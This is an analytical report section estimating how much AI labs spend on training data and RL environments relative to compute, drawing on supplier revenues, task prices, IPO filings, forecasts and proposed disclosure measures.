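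News reports do not always specify whether a revenue figure is gross or net, but the profit margin can show which it is. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that Mercor pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue and had a gross margin of 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Together, these shares account for the full amount customers pay, so the $614 million must be gross revenue.

Outsiders can also check a data company's figures against what it pays its contractors. According to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, Mercor was paying contractors more than $4 million a day in mid-2026, which was 60–70% of what it billed. That implies billings of at least $2.1 billion a year, close to the $2 billion the company announced.

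Annualised revenue can be far above what customers have paid. Mercor's annualised revenue of $2 billion means it billed about $167 million in June. Because it had been growing fast, its revenue for the first half of the year was equivalent to only $1.2 billion a year. Mercor forecasts annualised revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. If it grows steadily to that level, its customers will have paid about $1.8 billion over the year.

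Reported growth rates also need checking. According to 茄子's summary, Mercor's first-half revenue rose 70% from a year earlier. That would mean revenue was about $360 million in the first half of 2025 and at most $250 million in the second. But Mercor was growing quickly that year, so the 70% probably refers to some other period.

Some of suppliers' revenue also comes from buyers other than labs. Companies that build foundation models, the large general models that others adapt, supplied about $560 million, or 91%, of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Mercor expects to earn more from start-ups and large companies in other industries than from foundation model companies by 2028, and expects the foundation model companies' share to fall below a third by 2030. Snorkel already sells to businesses and the US government. Suppliers' revenues will therefore become a poorer guide to labs'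 spending, even if they are reported accurately.

Adding up labs' spending and suppliers' revenue can count the same money twice. If Anthropic spends $1 billion on environments, that money is also in the revenue of the companies that sold them. A supplier may also buy part of its product from another supplier, and both then count the same money as revenue. Suppliers also spend some of their data revenue on compute. Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). If it buys that inference from the labs it serves, part of their data spending returns to them as revenue.

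Growth at the fastest-growing young companies probably also exaggerates the growth of the whole market, because some of it may be work taken from other suppliers. After a security breach at Mercor in March 2026, Meta suspended its work with the company. If Meta took the same work to a rival, the rival's revenue rose without any increase in Meta's spending. Snorkel launched its data service only in September 2025, and some of its customers may have switched from older suppliers.

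### Prices and quantities

Outsiders can also estimate spending by multiplying the price of a task by the number of tasks a lab buys. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

An environment that is a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by Barber and Denain. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like the messaging program Slack. This cost is spread across the tasks that share the copy, so with 300 tasks, the expensive copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each task and the cheaper one adds about $67.

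Prices also depend on who else can buy the data. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. If a non-exclusive task costs $500, a lab with $1 billion could buy two million of them, but only 400,000 to 500,000 exclusive tasks. Suppliers also profit from non-exclusive deals, because they can make the data once and sell it to several customers. Micro1 earns a gross margin of 80–90% on ready-made data of this kind.

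Mercor's revenue gives a rough check on these prices. Its experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, and since it was rising, more than half must have come in the second quarter. If nearly all of that came from experts' work, customers paid at least $120 an hour. A task that takes an expert ten hours would then cost at least $1,200, which is within the range that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave.

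Labs also pay for the compute to train on the tasks they buy, which Mechanize estimates at about $2,400 per task. At that rate, a lab that spends $1 billion on tasks costing $1,000 each gets a million tasks and spends another $2.4 billion training on them. The table shows how the result changes with the price per task.

| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Compute to train on them |
|---|---|---|
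| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | $2.4 billion |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion |

The cheapest case, in which $1 billion buys five million tasks at $200 each, is unrealistic for Anthropic. Its training, research and internal use together took about $6 billion of compute in the first half of 2026. At that rate, five million tasks using $2,400 of compute each would take up all of that compute for a year. So Anthropic either pays more than $200 for most tasks, spends far less than $1 billion on them, or uses much less than $2,400 of compute on each.

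The calculation also explains why labs might accept high prices. A $200 task costs $2,600 once training is included, and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. Paying ten times as much for the task raises the total by only 69%, which may be worthwhile if the cheaper task has a faulty grader and wastes the compute. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its estimate of the training cost is also an average, and the actual cost must vary greatly between short and long tasks.

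The method's main weakness is that labs do not publish how many tasks they buy. Some publish how many they train on, but that number includes tasks they made themselves. At the prices above, buying the roughly 800,000 tasks used to train Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next would have cost between $160 million and $1.6 billion, but SWE-smith's automated pipeline made tasks for about three cents each, not counting labour.

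Contract size is a better test of whether a total is realistic. Barber and Denain report that contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. At $1 million a quarter, Anthropic would need 250 contracts running at once to spend $1 billion in a year. More likely, a few large suppliers receive much bigger contracts, in which case the prices that small start-ups quote may not be typical of what labs pay.

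### Company filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish audited accounts, which are more reliable than leaks. Anthropic filed a prospectus in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, but some of its audited figures have leaked.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes three main kinds of cost: serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Data purchases presumably fall under research and development, along with researchers' pay and most of the compute. Anthropic treats its compute as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split among training, research and serving.

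The accounts still give an upper limit on data spending. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives total operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. This leaves $5.3 billion for everything else, including staff and marketing. Unless Anthropic recorded some data as a long-term asset, its payments to data suppliers must have been well below $5.3 billion.

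A similar calculation for OpenAI mixes audited figures with a forecast. The company spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI had expected to spend a little over $9 billion on training that year. That leaves about $10 billion for researchers' pay, data and other research costs.

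These limits do not rule out the guess of $10 billion for the whole industry in 2025, but they make it look high. Split equally among five companies, it comes to $2 billion each. For Anthropic, $2 billion would have been 38% of all its costs other than compute, and twice what it discussed spending on environments in the year from September 2025, when the company was much larger.

The limits have become less informative as Anthropic has grown. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Sacra, an investment research site, reports an operating loss of $567 million and compute costs of $9.9 billion. Other costs therefore came to about $7.5 billion for the quarter. Around $2 billion of this matched employees' donations to charity, and much of the rest went on staff, marketing and fees to partners. Data could account for anything from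 a small part of the remainder to a few billion dollars.

### Staff, users and compute inside the lab

The methods described so far mostly measure what labs buy, but labs also produce data themselves. Asplund reports that every frontier lab has built its own pool of annotators or bought a stake in a supplier, while still using outside services to check data. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently brought substantially more of the work in-house.

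Labs build some environments in-house to avoid suppliers' profit margins, keep their training priorities secret, and use expertise they already have. Barber and Denain give AI research as an example of such expertise. The environments that matter most for automated AI research may therefore be the least visible in suppliers' revenues.

Job advertisements are one way to detect this work. Barber and Denain cite adverts from Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as evidence that labs build environments themselves. An outsider could count such adverts, estimate how many people do the work and multiply by their pay. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. If 5% of them worked mainly on data and each cost $1 million a year, including shares, the total would be $265 million. At 2% and $500,000, it would be $53 million, and at 10% and $1.5 million, almost $800 million.

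Job adverts cannot narrow the range of spending estimates much. A lab may use one advert to hire ten people, or leave it online after filling the post. Job titles are also a poor guide, because a research engineer may split their time between building environments and repairing training code. Adverts are better evidence of which kinds of data a lab has started to make than of how much it spends on them.

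AI companies get some data without buying it separately. A company with a popular product can turn its users' work into training tasks, as the makers of the coding tool Cursor do. Labs also partner with software companies, as Anthropic does with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. Barber and Denain think these partners probably help to build environments or tasks. In return, a lab might offer money, cheaper access to its models or a better connection to the partner's product.

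Which of these costs to count is partly arbitrary. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. To the extent that Anthropic trains on free users' conversations, some of this was a payment for data, but it also attracted future customers. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, twice DePue's estimate of a year's spending across all vendors. But Meta received a lasting stake in a business, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the price was for data.

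The largest hidden cost may be the compute that labs use to generate data. Transformer reports that some people guess labs use around 20% of their compute this way, which would mean billions of dollars a year at each of the largest labs. For Anthropic, 20% of all compute would have cost $1.5 billion in 2025 and $1.8 billion in the first half of 2026.

The 20% is only a guess, and it depends on where the line is drawn between data generation and training. If a model's attempts at RL tasks count as data generation, the share could be much higher. The $2,400 of compute per task would then be a data cost, and including it in training compute as well would count it twice.

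### Data spending compared with compute spending

The table compares the available figures for data spending with compute spending over roughly the same period. The data figures leave out the cost of labs' own staff and of the compute labs use to generate data.

| Buyer and period | Data spending | Compute spending | Data relative to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $0.5 billion (forecast) | $5 billion, for research and development | 10% |
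| Anthropic, October 2025 to September 2026 | $1 billion (discussed, environments only) | $21.8 billion, for all uses | 5% |
| All vendors' customers, mid-2026 | $7 billion a year | At least $37 billion a year | At most 19% |

The compute figure in the last row covers only two labs. It adds Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, scaled up to a year, to the $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2026. Google, Meta and other buyers of data also spend heavily on compute, so the true percentage must be lower. This fits Transformer's description of billions of dollars a year for outside data and tens of billions for compute.

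For Anthropic, the ratio of data spending to compute spending depends heavily on which period's compute spending is used. A data budget of $1 billion would have equalled 14% of the $7.3 billion it spent on compute in 2025, but only 5% of its compute spending over the 12 months to September 2026, which was three times as high. Anthropic may well have raised its data budget since, in which case dividing an old plan for data by current compute spending would make data look less important than it is.

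Counting data generation as data spending changes the comparison even more. If Anthropic used 20% of its compute over those 12 months to generate data, it spent about $4.4 billion on this, over four times what it had discussed paying for environments. Moving that amount from compute to data raises the ratio from 5% to 31%. If the 20% applies only to compute for training, research and internal use, the ratio is about 20%. The ratio therefore depends more on an uncertain guess about how the lab uses its compute than on any plausible error in suppliers' revenues.

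### Forecasts to 2030

DePue expects labs to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Slator forecasts growth of 18% a year, to about $21.5 billion in 2031, which implies about $18 billion in 2030. The two forecasts start from similar totals, but within four years DePue's is more than five times Slator's.

Spending would have to grow by about 94% a year to rise from $7 billion to $100 billion in four years. Mercor's forecast for the second half of 2026 implies almost the same pace. Slator's 18% looks low beside the recent growth of the companies that supply labs. But Slator's market includes older, slower-growing services, and some of the young companies' growth has come from taking business from rivals.

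How much a lab should spend on data depends on how quickly extra data becomes less useful and how cheaply the lab can make its own. DePue reasons that labs should eventually spend similar amounts on data and compute because the two are equally important, but equal importance does not imply equal spending. For example, if models become able to build good environments, labs might rely on data more than ever while paying suppliers less.

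Even under DePue's forecast, spending on data would remain far below spending on compute if compute keeps growing at its recent pace. Spending on data would roughly double each year, while spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic in late 2026. Growth in compute spending will probably slow before 2030, but that spending starts from a much higher level. OpenAI alone expects to spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030, or about $130 billion a year over five years. That is more than the $100 billion a year that DePue expects the whole industry to be spending on data by then.

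## What the indicators can and cannot show

Anthropic discussed spending about 5% as much on RL environments as on compute. A company's spending on an input indicates how much a little more of that input would help. Data could still become a bottleneck, though, if compute grew many times over while the amount of data stayed the same.

### From a share of costs to an elasticity

Suppose a lab spends $90 million on compute and $10 million on data to train a model. If it spends well, the last dollar of compute improves the model as much as the last dollar of data, since otherwise the lab would move money from one to the other. 1% more compute costs $900,000 and 1% more data costs $100,000, so the extra compute helps nine times as much. If 1% more of both improves the result by 1%, compute contributes 0.9% and data 0.1%. Each input's elasticity, the percentage improvement from 1% more of that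 input, therefore equals its share of the cost.

Cunningham and colleagues use this rule for research effort, an index they can define so that 1% more of every input yields 1% more effort. AI capabilities have no such natural unit, so for data and training compute the cost shares give only the ratio of the two elasticities. Labs may also misjudge what to buy, and then the shares show what a lab believes each input is worth. OpenAI probably made this mistake in 2024 when it forecast that its data costs would fall by 60%.

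The rule also assumes that a lab pays for the data it uses and can buy more at the same price. But labs got most of their pretraining text free, and they cannot quickly increase the supply of the rarest experts by paying more. In both cases the lab pays less than the data is worth to it, so data's share of the cost understates how much data matters.

### When compute grows and data does not

The substitution formula used earlier for compute and labour also works for data and compute. If σ is their elasticity of substitution, then:

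data's cost share / compute's cost share = constant × (compute / data)^((1 − σ)/σ)

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so tripling compute while data stays fixed triples the ratio. This calculation values each input at its marginal product, which is what one more unit would add. In practice, labs would have to bid up the price of data until it matched that value. The table continues the example of the lab that starts with 10% of its costs in data.

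| Compute | Data's share of cost | Result | Improvement from 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.75% |
| 9 | 50% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 27 | 75% | 7.5 | 0.25% |

Without more data, the result can never exceed 10, however many chips the lab buys, even though compute looks like almost all that matters in the first row. A lab that tripled its compute every year would go from the first row to the last in three years.

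If σ were 1, data's share would stay at 10%. If σ were 2, it would fall to about 6% after the first tripling. A single year's accounts are the same in all three cases, so only the change in data's share over time could help distinguish the cases.

### Why a rise or a fall is ambiguous

Data's share could also rise because labs find a profitable new use for data. Once labs learned to train models in RL environments, for example, good tasks became worth paying for, even if they were no harder to produce than before. Spending on data could also rise because AI is doing well. As DePue suggests, a dataset that makes a model 1% better may be worth little while the model can do half of a job, but a great deal if it lets the model do the whole job.

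Prices and quantities would help to show whether data is scarce or labs have found a new use for it. Scarcity would raise the price of data relative to compute and lead labs to use less data per unit of compute, whereas a new use would lead them to use more. Outsiders know roughly what tasks cost but not how many tasks labs buy. Tasks also get harder every year, so a higher price may only reflect more hours of work. The hourly pay of one kind of expert would be a better sign of scarcity than the price of a task.

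A falling share could mean that data matters less, perhaps because models can now learn from fewer examples. It could also mean that AI has taken over the work of producing data. Suppose the lab in the example replaces half of its data purchases with environments built by its own agents, and spends the same amount on inference to build them. Data's share falls from 10% to 5%, although the lab uses as much data as before.

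A severe shortage can even keep spending on data low, because a lab can't buy the records it needs most if nobody will sell them. Forethought notes, for example, that companies selling AI to businesses now commonly promise never to train on their customers' data.

Total data spending also combines data bought for different purposes. Forethought considers separately whether data will delay the automation of AI research, slow an intelligence explosion, or slow the spread of AI through the economy afterwards. A lab that buys thousands of legal and medical tasks is mostly working on spreading AI through the economy. Its data spending could double without showing anything about automated AI research, especially since labs tend to build environments for AI research themselves.

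### Reading spending and automation together

Knowing whether AI is taking over the construction of environments would make some of these explanations less likely. One possible measure is the number of human hours per accepted task. In the table, data spending means payments to suppliers and to staff who produce data, excluding the cost of the compute used to generate it.

| Data spending relative to compute | Automation of environment building | What this suggests |
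|---|---|---|
| Rising | Little progress | Data is probably becoming a bottleneck, because labs are paying more for work that AI can't do. A new use for human-made data is the main alternative. |
| Rising | Fast progress | Labs want more data even as it gets cheaper to make. Any bottleneck is probably in what people still supply, such as expert judgement and reliable graders. |
| Falling | Fast progress | AI is probably replacing purchased data. The limit may shift to the compute needed to generate and test tasks. |
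| Falling | Little progress | Data may matter less than it did, or labs may be unable to buy what they need. Progress on skills that lack data would help to decide between these. |

A lab can fit several rows of the table at once. For example, agents already build many coding environments, while people still write most of the grading guides for professional work. An average over both would hide a shortage in one of them. The table is therefore most useful when applied to a single field, and AI research is the most useful one for this debate.

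When data spending falls and automation is fast, the quality of synthetic tasks also needs checking, because a lab might have cut its purchases too early and filled the gap with poor ones. Comparing how much models gain from synthetic and human-made tasks would reveal this.

### Does data spending double twice as fast?

Herbie Bradley, who suggested the distinction between quantity, quality and coverage, has claimed that data spending doubles in about half the time that compute does. Taken literally, this claim is about growth rates, not amounts. If data spending grew ninefold from $7 billion in a year while compute spending tripled from $37 billion, labs would still add more money for compute ($74 billion) than for data ($56 billion).

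Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so the claim's implications depend heavily on what "compute" means. The table uses growth rates for the two labs' compute spending from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, along with growth rates from Epoch AI's data on chip sales and from The Decoder's report that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027.

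| Measure of compute | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Yearly growth in data spending if the claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4x | 6 months | 16x |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3x | 7.6 months | 9x |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5x | 9 months | 6x |
| OpenAI's planned training spending | 2x | 12 months | 4x |

Some suppliers have grown this fast. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $2 billion in 16 months, doubling about every 3.7 months. Micro1 and Snorkel grew even faster. But these young companies probably grew faster than the market as a whole.

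The claim fits the whole market poorly. If data spending had grown even fourfold a year to reach DePue's $7 billion in mid-2026, the whole industry would have been spending about $440 million a year in mid-2024. OpenAI alone expected to spend $500 million on training data that year. At ninefold growth, the industry's total in 2024 would have been only about $86 million. OpenAI's figure may include costs that DePue leaves out, but at the faster rates the gap is probably too large for those costs to explain. DePue's forecast for 2030 implies that data spending doubles about every 12.5 months, which is slower than either lab's compute spending.

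The apparent growth between two other estimates is weak support for Bradley, because it probably reflects a change in definition. AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), an article based on a talk by Sean Cai, gives $10–15 billion a year for each lab, without establishing what the figure covers. That is at least ten times the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments in 2025. A single lab at that level would spend more than DePue's total for all vendors, so Cai's figure may include staff or compute.

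Bradley may still be right about spending on RL environments alone. That spending started from almost nothing, so it could have doubled every few months while older kinds of data work grew slowly. The available totals do not separate the two well enough to check.

If the claim were true of all data spending, it could not stay true for long. Suppose Anthropic's data spending is 5% of its compute spending, and its compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year. Data spending would reach 20% of compute spending after one year and 80% after two, and would overtake it in the third. Labs would then have strong reasons to find a cheaper substitute.

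Rapid growth in data spending would also closely match the earlier example. With σ at 0.5, a fixed quantity of data and a constant price for compute, tripling compute raises data spending ninefold, so data spending doubles in half the time that compute does. In that example, the whole rise comes from the price of data, but labs have been buying much more data, as the growth in hours worked by Mercor's experts shows. Rapid growth in spending would therefore be good evidence that labs value data, but much weaker evidence that they can't obtain enough of it.

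### Measures that labs could collect

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 ways to track how far AI research is automated and what effects this has. They rate how feasible and how commercially sensitive each one is. The table lists those most relevant to bottlenecks.

| Measure | What it could show | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether compute is replacing paid labour | High | Moderate |
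| How labs divide their compute | How much goes to agents, experiments and training | Moderate to high | High |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether labs need fewer people, or some gain far more from AI | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work still needs people | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Where researchers think AI helps | High | Low |
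| Gains in compute efficiency | How fast AI software is improving | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |

Compute's share of research spending is compute costs for research and development divided by all research and development spending. It is the easiest financial measure to compile because labs already record these costs for budgets and taxes. Chan and colleagues point out that factors other than automation can also raise it, such as larger training runs, more expensive chips or waste. Knowing how labs divide their compute would help distinguish automation from larger training runs.

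Neither measure distinguishes spending on data from other spending. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion on research compute, $3 billion on researchers and $1 billion on data from experts. Compute's share is 60%. If the lab doubles its spending on data, the share falls to 55%, which looks like the lab is automating less research even if its agents do as much as before. If it instead moves half of the original $1 billion from data to inference, the share rises to 65%. If labs reported data spending separately, readers could easily see the reason for both changes.

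Public estimates also don't show how much labs spend on data. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* finds that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more on compute than on everything else combined. But Epoch AI divides spending into compute for research and development, other compute, staff and "other", with no separate category for data, and it can't separate out staff for Anthropic.

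A lab could fill part of the gap with a program that labels each job on its computing cluster, as Chan and colleagues suggest for classifying compute use. A label for jobs that generate training data would replace the guess that labs use 20% of their compute for this. Similarly, time-tracking software could record the hours researchers spend building and checking environments.

Most of these measures show automation only after it has happened. They can also miss the step that matters most. Chan and colleagues describe a lab that has automated nearly all its research but still depends on people for one activity, such as setting its direction. Automating that activity might greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measures. The number of researchers could even rise before that activity is automated, because people become more valuable when AI does everything else.

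### What outsiders have asked labs to disclose

Cunningham and colleagues name three main gaps: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside labs, how labs divide research spending among people, data, experiment compute and inference, and how much AI contributes directly, as measured, for example, by its share of technical advances. They also ask for figures on the compute used to train models since 2024, including compute used after pretraining.

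Total spending would be more useful with an index of the prices labs pay. If a lab's research budget triples while its average input price falls by 20%, it buys 3.75 times as much research input. No standard index fits, because the price of computing falls quickly while wages do not. This difference also affects data spending, because much of it goes to paying experts.

The think tank IFP has asked labs to publish how much of their progress came from algorithms, data, reinforcement learning and other sources. This breakdown would provide direct evidence on the disputed question of whether algorithmic progress was really data progress. The figures would still depend on how each lab divided credit among the sources, since part of the gain from a new dataset may appear only with a new algorithm.

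### Asking managers, or running the experiment

The survey of research managers that Cunningham and colleagues propose could also ask what would happen if a lab had more data, more compute or both. Doubling is probably too small an increase to ask about, because few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish between values of σ. If data and compute have equal weights, doubling one of them raises the result by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2. The answers would be much further apart for a tenfold increase, though managers would have less experience to base them on.

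The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues suggest would provide experimental results instead of opinions, but it would cost much more. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also proposes randomising compute budgets, as well as running experiments to isolate the contribution of data to software progress.

To test whether data is the limit, a lab could train four copies of one model, on either 1,000 or 2,000 tasks and with either a normal or a doubled compute budget. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 of compute per task, the four runs would cost about $14 million, or $43 million if the lab ran each three times to reduce the effect of chance. A large lab could afford this, but most academics could not. The lab would also have to repeat the trial for different kinds of task, because a model with plenty of coding practice may still lack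 practice at research judgement.

### Secrecy and gaming

IFP believes the commercial and geopolitical concerns about sharing such information are manageable. The leading labs probably already know most of the industry-wide technical facts, and the public has a strong interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research. IFP still opposes legally requiring companies to publish these measures, and would limit legal disclosure requirements to information about managing risk.

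The argument is stronger for a lab's total data spending than for a breakdown by field. DePue credits targeted data collection for OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity, so a list of purchases could reveal what a lab plans to do next. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the industry. With only about five large buyers, each lab could subtract its own spending from the total and learn something about its rivals, though delaying publication would make that information less useful.

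Once investors or regulators watch a measure, labs have reasons to influence it. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. A company raising money might overstate it. Such a company could lower its reported data purchases by hiring its suppliers' experts directly, or by counting the inference used to build environments as ordinary research compute. It could also raise the share of AI-built tasks it accepts by relaxing its checks.

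Fixed definitions and outside auditors would make this harder. An auditor who could see only supplier contracts would miss work that a lab had moved in-house. With access to payroll and computing cluster records as well, the auditor would probably notice it, because the cost would reappear there.
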